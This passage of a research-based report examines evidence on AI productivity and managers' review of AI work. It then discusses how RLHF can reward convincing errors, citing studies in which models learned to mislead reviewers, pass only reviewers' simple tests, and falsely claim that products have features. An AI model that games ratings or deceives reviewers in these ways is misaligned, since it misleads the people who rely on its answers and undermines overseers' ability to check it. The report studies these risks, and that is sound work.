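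For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 10 minutes on six of them and an hour on the other four, for an average saving of 30 minutes. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of only 10 minutes. Adding thousands of tasks selected the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 20 minutes too low.

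A reanalysis of the data gives some support to this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted would be substantially quicker with AI. If the missing tasks were like these, including them would have raised the average. The comparison also suggests that programmers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor at judging how much.

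Some programmers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly gave up on the long tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also made recruitment harder. Programmers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

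The true effect could be slightly or much higher than METR's estimates, and the people best placed to say refused to take part. Their refusal shows how much they valued AI but not how much time it saved them, because the programmers in the first trial also believed, wrongly, that it was helping.

### What technical workers reported in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

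Gains in speed and value differ because people take on different work when AI makes it quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. That is a tenfold increase in speed, but if the researcher would never have built the chart by hand, AI has produced a chart without saving nine hours. The research organisation Epoch AI treats its own estimates of how long engineers would have needed without AI as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI they would have built less or built something different.

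Three times the speed would mean 67% less time per task, a far larger saving than either estimate from METR's second trial. Some of the difference is probably real, because the survey took place later, covered different people and included the kinds of work that programmers had kept out of the trial. However, respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work in March 2025 by a factor of 1.3, and that month was in the middle of the period in which METR measured a slowdown among the programmers it was studying.

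METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. Two of them had public work it could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial how easily people overestimate AI, or they may have over-corrected in response to it. Selection is a problem here too, this time probably in favour of AI, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and enthusiasts may have been keener to reply.

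Respondents appeared to believe their answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. But nobody had to pay, and METR regards this as weak evidence.

### Field studies of output

Other researchers have measured what people produce in their ordinary jobs, and several have found substantial gains. In a well-known study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer support agents at a software company that introduced a generative AI assistant. The assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 36% among novices, according to Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*. It had little effect on the most experienced staff, which is consistent with METR's trial, where every programmer was an expert on the project.

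Some of the improvement may have come from learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before it was introduced. They had gained experience in the meantime, so the AI may not have caused all of the improvement.

This study is relevant to the email company, which was planning to replace its staff. If an AI assistant let them answer 15% more emails an hour, the labour cost would fall from $3.00 to about $2.61 per email. Adding $0.20 for the AI and the existing $0.60 for errors gives a full cost of $3.41, which is $0.19 less than before. Letting the AI answer alone would raise the cost by $0.35. The comparison assumes that the assistant would leave the error rate unchanged and that the company could use the time saved. A favourable result for staff working with AI doesn't show that the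 AI can do the job without them.

Programmers have also produced more with AI in randomised trials at work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes trials with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Programmers with access to AI completed 26% more tasks on average. The gain was concentrated among junior programmers, while senior programmers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. These trials had far more participants than METR's, but programmers can complete more tasks by dividing the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly choosing whether the programmer could use AI for it.

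AI can make results worse when the task does not suit it. Cho and colleagues report that, in an experiment with management consultants, those who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct on a task beyond its abilities. They did better on tasks within its abilities. Newer models can do many more tasks, but a manager who has watched AI succeed at one task still needs to test it on the next.

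More recent evidence also points to real gains. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) randomly gave some of 1,174 adults an AI assistant for a realistic business problem. The assistant improved performance at every level of education, most of all among the less educated. Everyone then did a follow-up exercise without AI, in which differences in education still affected performance. The experiment was online and paid people by results, so it measures what AI can do for a motivated person on one task rather than what it does for a firm.

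Firms may also care about what workers retain. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding, which could make the code more expensive to repair.

The largest recent measurement comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI to tens of thousands of the company's engineers. They measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of changes accepted into a project's code. They used engineers who never adopted the agents to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them.

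Between January 5 and April 29, 2026, early adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). This gain was in addition to whatever engineers already got from older AI tools, which Microsoft had provided for years. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier study of Cursor users, the gain disappeared by the third month.

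Microsoft's engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways that affected the result. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested for this by repeating their analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025. They found a change of –1.1%, which was indistinguishable from zero, as it should have been. This makes a lasting difference between the groups a less likely explanation, but adopters could still have started busier projects in January.

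The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another and found that engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more when they used one on at least five days. This does not show that making everyone use agents daily would have the same effect. Engineers might use an agent more often and merge more pull requests in weeks when they have many small, easy changes to make.

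Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as value delivered and that they may have missed drawbacks such as more complicated code. They also disclose that they work for a company that sells AI tools. Still, their study measured behaviour rather than opinion, with tools from 2026, and is better evidence of a gain than any of the surveys.

### From faster tasks to more output

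Studies of programming tend to find smaller gains when they measure what people produce than when they ask people what they believe. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026), a review published in November, found that positive effects were more common in studies of perceived productivity than in those with objective or statistical measures. The reviewed studies are hard to combine because they used 187 different indicators in total, and a typical study used only five.

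*Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, reports a range of about 70 percentage points between the highest and lowest results. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain in 2025, which is near the top, and METR's trial found a 19% slowdown, which is the lowest. The review attributes the difference between these two results entirely to how they were measured, because both studies involved models of similar age. That goes too far, since the two groups also worked on different projects and tasks. The 39-point gap between believed and measured gains within METR's trial is a better estimate of how wrong people's beliefs are, because both figures come from the same programmers.

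Gains also shrink between writing code and delivering something useful. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes research by Demirer and colleagues in which the gains associated with programmers' use of AI were smaller for whole projects and published releases than for commits, the individual changes that programmers save as they work. App marketplaces had more new applications, but total use of applications had not risen to match. A firm that counted commits would have reported the largest gain, even though its customers might not have noticed any improvement.

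Reports of large gains on tasks and small gains for firms can both be accurate. Suppose AI makes workers 15% more productive at certain tasks, which take up 4% of the firm's working hours. The firm's productivity then rises by about 0.6%, which happens to be the figure implied by the financial executives for 2025. If the tasks took up 40% of working hours, the gain would be about 6%, provided that the firm had a use for the extra work. A manager who applies the 15% to the whole payroll will expect 25 times the actual gain in the first case.

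## How managers judge work that AI has produced

A manager can see within seconds whether a document is fluent, well organised and confident in tone, but checking whether it is correct takes longer. Suppose the email company's AI tells a customer that she will get a $48 refund within five working days because she returned her kettle inside the 30-day limit. The reply is polite, specific and free of spelling mistakes, but a reviewer can confirm it only by checking her order and the refund policy.

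Omissions are harder to spot, because nothing in the reply marks them. If the customer also asked the company to delete her account and the reply ignores that request, the reviewer will notice only by reading her original email. A reply can also be accurate and complete but wrong for the case, for example if it offers a voucher to somebody who has already refused it twice.

If reading a reply takes 20 seconds and checking it takes three minutes, 100 replies take about half an hour to read and five hours to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, models a worker who weighs this extra effort. It concludes that some workers will rationally hand over too much and check too little, even if the AI improves at the task and the workers have no bias in its favour.

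Judging work by its appearance was a more reasonable shortcut when people wrote everything, since a colleague who was careful with the wording was often careful with the facts too. A language model can write just as fluently when its facts are wrong, and training on human approval can make its errors harder to spot.

### Confidence without accuracy

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely language models' answers to multiple-choice questions were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

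Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people are more likely to accept a wrong answer when an AI argues for it persuasively. In one of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An assistant later disputed an answer that each student had got right and felt about 95% sure of. Among students who saw only a one-line message calling a wrong answer correct, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025.

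The assistant was equally wrong in both cases, so the difference came from the conversation. The experiment cannot separate the effects of fluency, length, confident tone and invented evidence. Across the four experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, so these percentages do not predict how often an ordinary office assistant would mislead people.

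The main purpose of the research was to find out whether people learn which assistants to trust. Before the disputed question, each student had discussed or seen advice on four others, and the assistant had been right on all four or wrong on all four. Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each question. Among students who held conversations, these proportions then accepted the assistant's wrong answer to the final question:

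| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much warier of the bad assistant. Students who did not learn them trusted it about as much as the good one, and the gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, the final questions were ones students felt unsure about. About nine in ten of those who received no feedback accepted the assistant's answer, whatever its record. They rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but did not rely on it less.

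Knowledge of the subject gave some protection. In the first conversations of the two earliest experiments, which concerned questions that students had felt sure about, the assistant persuaded 84% of the participants it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The participants in all four experiments were students or people recruited online, and they were not allowed to look anything up. Managers can look things up, but those at the email company did not open the customer records, so they were in the same position as the students who never learned the correct answers. Another month of reading replies might not have made them more suspicious.

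*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes a related experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and predicted what the price would be in a month. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the others discussed the share with peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Talking to peers made forecasts more cautious and more accurate.

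Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price, so the accuracy result depends heavily on how the shares happened to move. If they had soared that month, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The rise in confidence is more informative, because it did not depend on the market. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several causes, including deference to an apparent authority and ChatGPT's reliance on past trends. Research on language models supports the second explanation. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that the models predicted that recent trends in share prices would continue, although individual shares tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. The executives may therefore have picked up both their optimism and their confidence from ChatGPT.

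### Managers looking for known errors

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested managers on the kind of document they review at work. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About a week later, 857 of them returned for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents. The researchers had planted known mistakes, called seeded errors, in these documents to measure how many each reviewer caught.

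Managers in the same field all received the same documents, but each was randomly assigned one of three accounts of who had produced them. One group read that they themselves had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart. A third group read the same about Alex, a human employee. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the label, not the quality of any real AI system.

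Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews on recall, the share of errors that a manager caught, and precision, the share of flagged passages that really were errors. They combined the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a document has ten errors and a manager flags six passages, four of them correctly, the manager has a recall of 40%, a precision of 67% and an F1 of 0.5. F1 falls if the manager misses more errors or flags more correct text.

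On average, the "AI employee" label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Its estimated effect on recall was close to zero, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a large average effect is unlikely. Managers also reviewed the human employee's work no better or worse than the AI tool's.

Managers did badly under every label. Those who believed an AI tool had written the documents caught only 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the passages they flagged contained no error. At that catch rate, the email company's managers would catch about ten of the 25 wrong replies in every 100 and approve the other 15, close to the 17 or more they did approve. The comparison is rough because the managers in the experiment were short of time and their documents contained several errors each, so in practice someone who caught one error might have sent the whole document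 back.

Among the same managers, 88% of those in the "AI tool" group would rather spend money on improving and integrating the AI system than on hiring more people. The figure was about the same among managers who believed they had been reviewing a human's work, so managers probably held this preference before they reviewed the documents.

### The "AI employee" label

About 23% of the managers surveyed said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. Among these managers, the "AI employee" label did seem to matter.

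| Outcome | Effect of the label on all managers | Effect where AI is on the chart | Starting level in that subgroup ("AI tool" label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | No change | –0.07 | 0.44 |
| Share of errors caught | No change | –7 points | 37% |
| Requests for further review | +3 points | +22 points | 50% |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | –2 points | –9 points | 51% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | +3 points | +8 points | 19% |

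Wiles and colleagues think that calling an AI an "employee" shifts responsibility away from managers, who can blame an employee for mistakes but regard a tool's mistakes as their own. The label would have this effect only where people already take the idea seriously. Somebody in the firm still has to answer for the error, however, because an AI cannot be disciplined or held liable.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. If 23% of the managers who completed the experiment were in the subgroup, only about 60 of them saw each label. If the label worked the same way in both kinds of firm, a difference in F1 at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 30 experiments. The researchers made this comparison for about two dozen outcomes, so one such result could easily be chance. The increase in requests for review is stronger evidence, since a difference that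 large would occur by chance in only about one in 250 experiments. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, but they do not say that they also registered the split between firms.

Firms that put AI agents on their organization charts are also larger than other firms, and their managers are more junior and use AI more often. The researchers found no similar pattern when they divided the sample by AI use, firm size or whether the firm was in the technology industry. This makes those explanations less likely, but some other difference could still be responsible. A firm with AI agents on its chart would have good reason to run its own test with seeded errors, but other firms have little reason to worry about the label.

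Summaries of the research have often omitted that the fall in error detection applied only to a minority of managers. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) published the findings in Harvard Business Review as *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. Three of the four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that advises companies on AI. BCG's summary of the article says that managers found 18% fewer errors, without mentioning this limit. Rogelberg (2026) also omits it in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* does report that the label barely mattered to most managers. It describes a July 2026 version of the paper, which still gives a fall of about 16% in error detection for the minority.

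The extra requests for review may also have been sensible, although Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road." The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them if they had caught more. By that standard, the "AI employee" label made managers in the subgroup more likely to choose correctly.

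A second reviewer could make up for the errors they missed. Suppose every second reviewer catches 41% of the remaining errors. Under the "AI tool" label, managers catch 37% and ask for help half the time, so the firm catches about 50% of errors in total:

37% + (50% × 63% × 41%) ≈ 50%

Under the "AI employee" label, managers catch 30% of errors themselves and ask for a second review 72% of the time, which brings the total caught to about 51%. The firm would catch roughly the same share of errors but pay for 44% more second reviews. This estimate is optimistic, because errors that one person misses are often hard for the next person to see. Second reviewers may also check less carefully if they assume the manager has already done so.

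### Faulty work passed to colleagues

When a manager approves faulty work, somebody else often has to deal with it. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab popularized the term in a 2025 Harvard Business Review article. Of the 1,150 full-time American employees they surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Those employees estimated that each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with.

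BetterUp has a commercial interest in workplace problems. The survey also relied on respondents to recognise AI-generated work, and they may have blamed AI for bad work by humans. In the last of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 53% of participants who had chatted with a human adviser thought the adviser was an AI. The survey leaves out any faulty work that recipients accepted as good, which may do more damage than the work they had to fix. The responses show that many employees are annoyed by what they receive, but they are a poor basis for estimating the cost.

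In a small classroom study, Khajehpour and Pina (2026, *Human, AI, or both?*) timed how long management students took to correct AI-made slides. Eleven groups prepared slides comparing the economies of two countries. Each group first made the slides by hand, then had ChatGPT make them (GPT-5 with Deep Research, January 2026), and then corrected ChatGPT's version. Some of ChatGPT's charts had smooth, professional-looking curves that did not follow the real data.

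On average, the AI version took about 40% less time to produce than the handmade slides, but corrections used up most of the saving, so the whole job took about as long either way. Among the ten groups with complete timings, six saved time and four lost it. One group spent 415 minutes of combined working time on the AI version, compared with 175 minutes by hand. In three of the four groups that lost time, even the AI's first draft took longer than the handmade slides. In the fourth, the draft took 55 minutes less, so a manager who saw only that draft would have expected a saving, but corrections then took 175 minutes.

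Executives report much larger time savings from AI than their staff do, perhaps partly because staff correct AI's work without managers seeing it. Section, a company that sells AI training, surveyed 5,000 white-collar workers, and The Wall Street Journal covered the results in January 2026. More than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while about two-thirds of staff outside management said it saved them less than two hours or no time at all. Section benefits if employers conclude that their staff need help to use AI well.

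Some of the gap could be real. Executives spend much of their time reading reports and writing messages, and in the Department for Business and Trade's observations, Copilot saved the most time on summarising reports. Executives can also save time by passing a draft to a colleague to check, which takes up the colleague's time instead. Staff may report small savings because they fear that their employer will give them more work or cut jobs.

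Nobody in the survey timed the work, so neither group's answers are reliable measurements. Programmers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed, and executives are further removed from most of the work they want to automate. Eight hours a week is nearly four times what UK government workers reported, which averaged 26 minutes a day, or about two hours a week. Executives who assume that everyone else saves as much time as they do will overestimate what the firm can gain.

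### Distrust of AI

People can also judge AI too harshly, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people lost confidence in a computer's forecasts faster than in a human's after both had made the same mistake. Many then chose the human even though the computer was more accurate. Later work by Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite effect, called algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

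The last experiment by Jones and colleagues compared human advisers with GPT-5. Participants learned the correct answer after every question. They accepted the AI's position 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. On the final question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, but one that had been right only half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Participants trusted the AI more at the start and lost more trust in it when it made mistakes. A manager who sees a few bad errors during a trial might therefore reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff do.

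Reviewers can also damage good work. In the study by Khajehpour and Pina, the AI slides scored an average of 85 out of 100, the handmade slides 81 and the corrected AI slides 84. Corrections raised the grades of two groups' AI slides from 50 to 70 and 90, but lowered the grades in five of the eleven groups, including three whose AI slides had scored 100. One group marked the AI's correct exchange-rate chart as wrong because it did not match their own incorrect chart.

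These results are only suggestive because there were so few groups, and slides that already scored 100 could not improve. The students were also asked to look for faults, which may have encouraged them to find some. Still, a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can reject good work as easily as approve bad work.

Managers may also resist AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). Each manager watched one of three videos, all about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it could displace workers, and the third, a control, gave neutral facts about AI companies.

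The video about job displacement reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI and to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with one in two in the control group. They also planned to employ fewer people, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not simply choosing workers over AI. Their lower enthusiasm for AI came about equally from seeing fewer benefits and more risks. The video gave them no reason to think AI did poor work and, if anything, implied that AI was fairly capable, since it could replace workers.

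The productivity video had no significant effect on average. More than 70% of the managers already had a positive view of AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, so most of them probably already believed the video's message. It did increase support for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams used AI little. Because most managers started out favourable, their support also had more room to fall than to rise, which could explain part of the difference between the two videos.

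Merritt and colleagues measured intentions immediately after participants watched a video, and managers may act differently when they have a budget and a deadline. The sample also came from an online panel, whose members tend to be comfortable with technology. But the experiment shows that information about something other than performance can change managers' willingness to adopt AI.

Managers who agree about AI's performance may still make different decisions about using it. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes a 2026 experiment by Colaiacovo and Koning with 199 company founders. Compared with pessimistic information, optimistic information raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about five percentage points and their willingness to let it work alone by about four. Yet founders who believed AI matched humans on about half of customer-service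 enquiries still disagreed sharply about whether to let it answer alone. Some of that disagreement may be justified, because a wrong answer costs a bank more than it costs a shop selling phone cases. The email company's managers could have limited the influence of their general feelings about AI by settling on a break-even error rate before they read any replies.

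## How training on human approval can raise ratings without raising accuracy

When managers approve replies without checking them, the number of errors they let through depends on the model as well as on the managers. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and those people also miss errors. Training can therefore raise a model's ratings either by making more of its answers correct or by making its wrong answers harder to spot.

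Suppose a share q of a system's outputs is correct. Reviewers approve correct outputs at rate s and wrong ones at rate f, which is the false approval rate. The approval rate A is then

A = qs + (1 − q)f

At the email company, 75% of replies are correct, so q is 0.75. Suppose the managers approve 95% of the correct replies (s = 0.95), because they occasionally reject a good one. If they approved 40% of the wrong replies, their approval rate would be 81%:

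0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 0.81

If f, the share of wrong replies that are approved, rose to 0.83, the approval rate would rise to the 92% that the managers reported, but accuracy would still be 75%. With f at 0.40, the system would have to get about 95% of replies right to reach the same approval rate. Managers who know only the approval rate cannot tell these two systems apart.

In the formula, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds s − f points to the approval rate, which is 0.55 points when f is 0.40 but only 0.12 when f is 0.83. Each extra point of false approval adds 1 − q, or 0.25 points. So when reviewers already miss most errors, as they do when f is 0.83, a developer training on approval can raise ratings about twice as fast by making errors more convincing as by removing them. The reverse holds for a very accurate model. If 95% of replies were correct, an extra point of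 false approval would add only 0.05 points, less than the 0.12 from an extra point of accuracy.

### How RLHF can reward convincing errors

RLHF usually uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs and gives each new output a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The correct answer affects the result only if the people comparing outputs know it or look it up.

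Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They consider questions in which the user has revealed a false belief, so the model can either agree or correct it. In a simplified case, all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another. Training then changes the odds of an agreeing answer as follows:

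odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × score gap)

Here β is the strength of the training, and the score gap is how much higher agreeing answers score. In the standard model of such comparisons, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

Suppose the model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training. It would agree 39% of the time after training with β at 1, and 76% with β at 5. The raters' preference is a mild 60% in both cases, but stronger training amplifies its effect. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would reach 7% with β at 5, so a model that already answers correctly and reliably has some protection.

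Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

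The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Where agreeing with the user scored higher than correcting them, considering more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic. On the remaining questions, which were the majority in these tests, it made the chosen answer more likely to correct the user, so optimising for ratings improved accuracy. Commercial developers' private reward models may do better or worse.

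Developers can produce the same effect without further training when they choose between finished versions of a model. Suppose one version answers 85% of emails correctly and makes obvious mistakes (f = 0.40), while another answers 75% correctly and makes convincing ones (f = 0.83). If s is 0.95 for both, reviewers would approve 87% of replies from the first version and 92% from the second, so a developer who chose by approval rate would pick the less accurate model.

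### An experiment with human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and accuracy before and after training on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, an average of 34 per puzzle.

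For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama 2, a small model from 2023, with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of earlier answers to the same kind of question, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle.

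Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False approval rate, before → after | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before → after |
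|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The rate at which reviewers approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Reviewers judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training, so the rise was not due to reviewers making less effort.

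Training changed the wrong answers in ways that defeated the reviewers' usual checks. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, or used invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. The programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on running their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's faulty program for the same puzzle passed 58% of the full set, but that model's faulty programs often failed the reviewer's first test.

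### The 2026 critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this experiment. When they ran its code for the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They looked for the cause and found two serious flaws.

The reward models scored each answer and argument without access to the passage, so they could recognise an argument that sounded right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training to about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the shortened passages still contained the answer, and estimated that 86–88% did not. Under these conditions, the model could learn to write more convincing arguments but could not learn to answer correctly.

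The researchers repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both models the whole passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

Since the researchers had changed several things at once, they ran another version that kept the new model and prompting but left out the missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, as it had when they reran the original code, so that decline must have depended partly on the older model or how they prompted it.

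Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the model that learned from earlier judgements, although its reward model had the same blind spot. They did not retrain the programming model either. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense programs that reviewers found hard to follow. The flaws in this task were less severe, so its result is probably the more reliable of the two.

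Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because real reviewers often have limited information and judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentioned the restrictions. The objection is strong, because Wen and colleagues had presented the experiment as a test of ordinary training, and a developer who found that its reward model was not given the source text would normally treat this as a bug.

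The human results still accurately describe what happened. Reviewers who could see the passage approved far more wrong answers from the trained models. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, but the critics did not repeat the test with human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of those errors reviewers would have caught.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to mislead reviewers when its reward depends on plausibility. It doesn't establish that well-run RLHF usually has this effect, or that 24 points is a typical size. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, noting that commercial systems have already learned to mislead people after developers optimised them for feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgements of paid annotators. Annotators may have instructions and source documents, which customers who click a thumbs-up button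 usually lack. The email company's managers approved replies without opening the customer records.

### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Raters sometimes lack information because the relevant events have not happened yet. A customer can rate a reply that promises a refund within five days as soon as she reads it, but she may not know whether the promise was true until the sixth day.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a shopping assistant to test the effect of delaying ratings. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer could see little more than their prices. The researchers trained one version on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had made a decision and learned whether the product met their requirement. A larger language model played the customer during training, and 200 people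 tried the trained assistants afterwards.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer (–1 to 1) | –0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have found the two assistants equally good. The value score was –1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing, so customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have done better, on average, by buying nothing.

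*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, compared what such an assistant, a small Llama 3 model, told customers before and after training for immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to separate questions suggested that it had mainly become less likely to report the facts, rather than much more confused about them.

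These experiments have a cleaner design than the one by Wen and colleagues because they were designed to study missing information, which the researchers could supply. But they used small, older models and a simulated customer, in a shop scenario where a false promise would please the customer. They show how far ratings and results can diverge under those conditions, but don't measure the gap in commercial assistants, whose developers train them on many other kinds of data.

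### Agreement, flattery and user ratings

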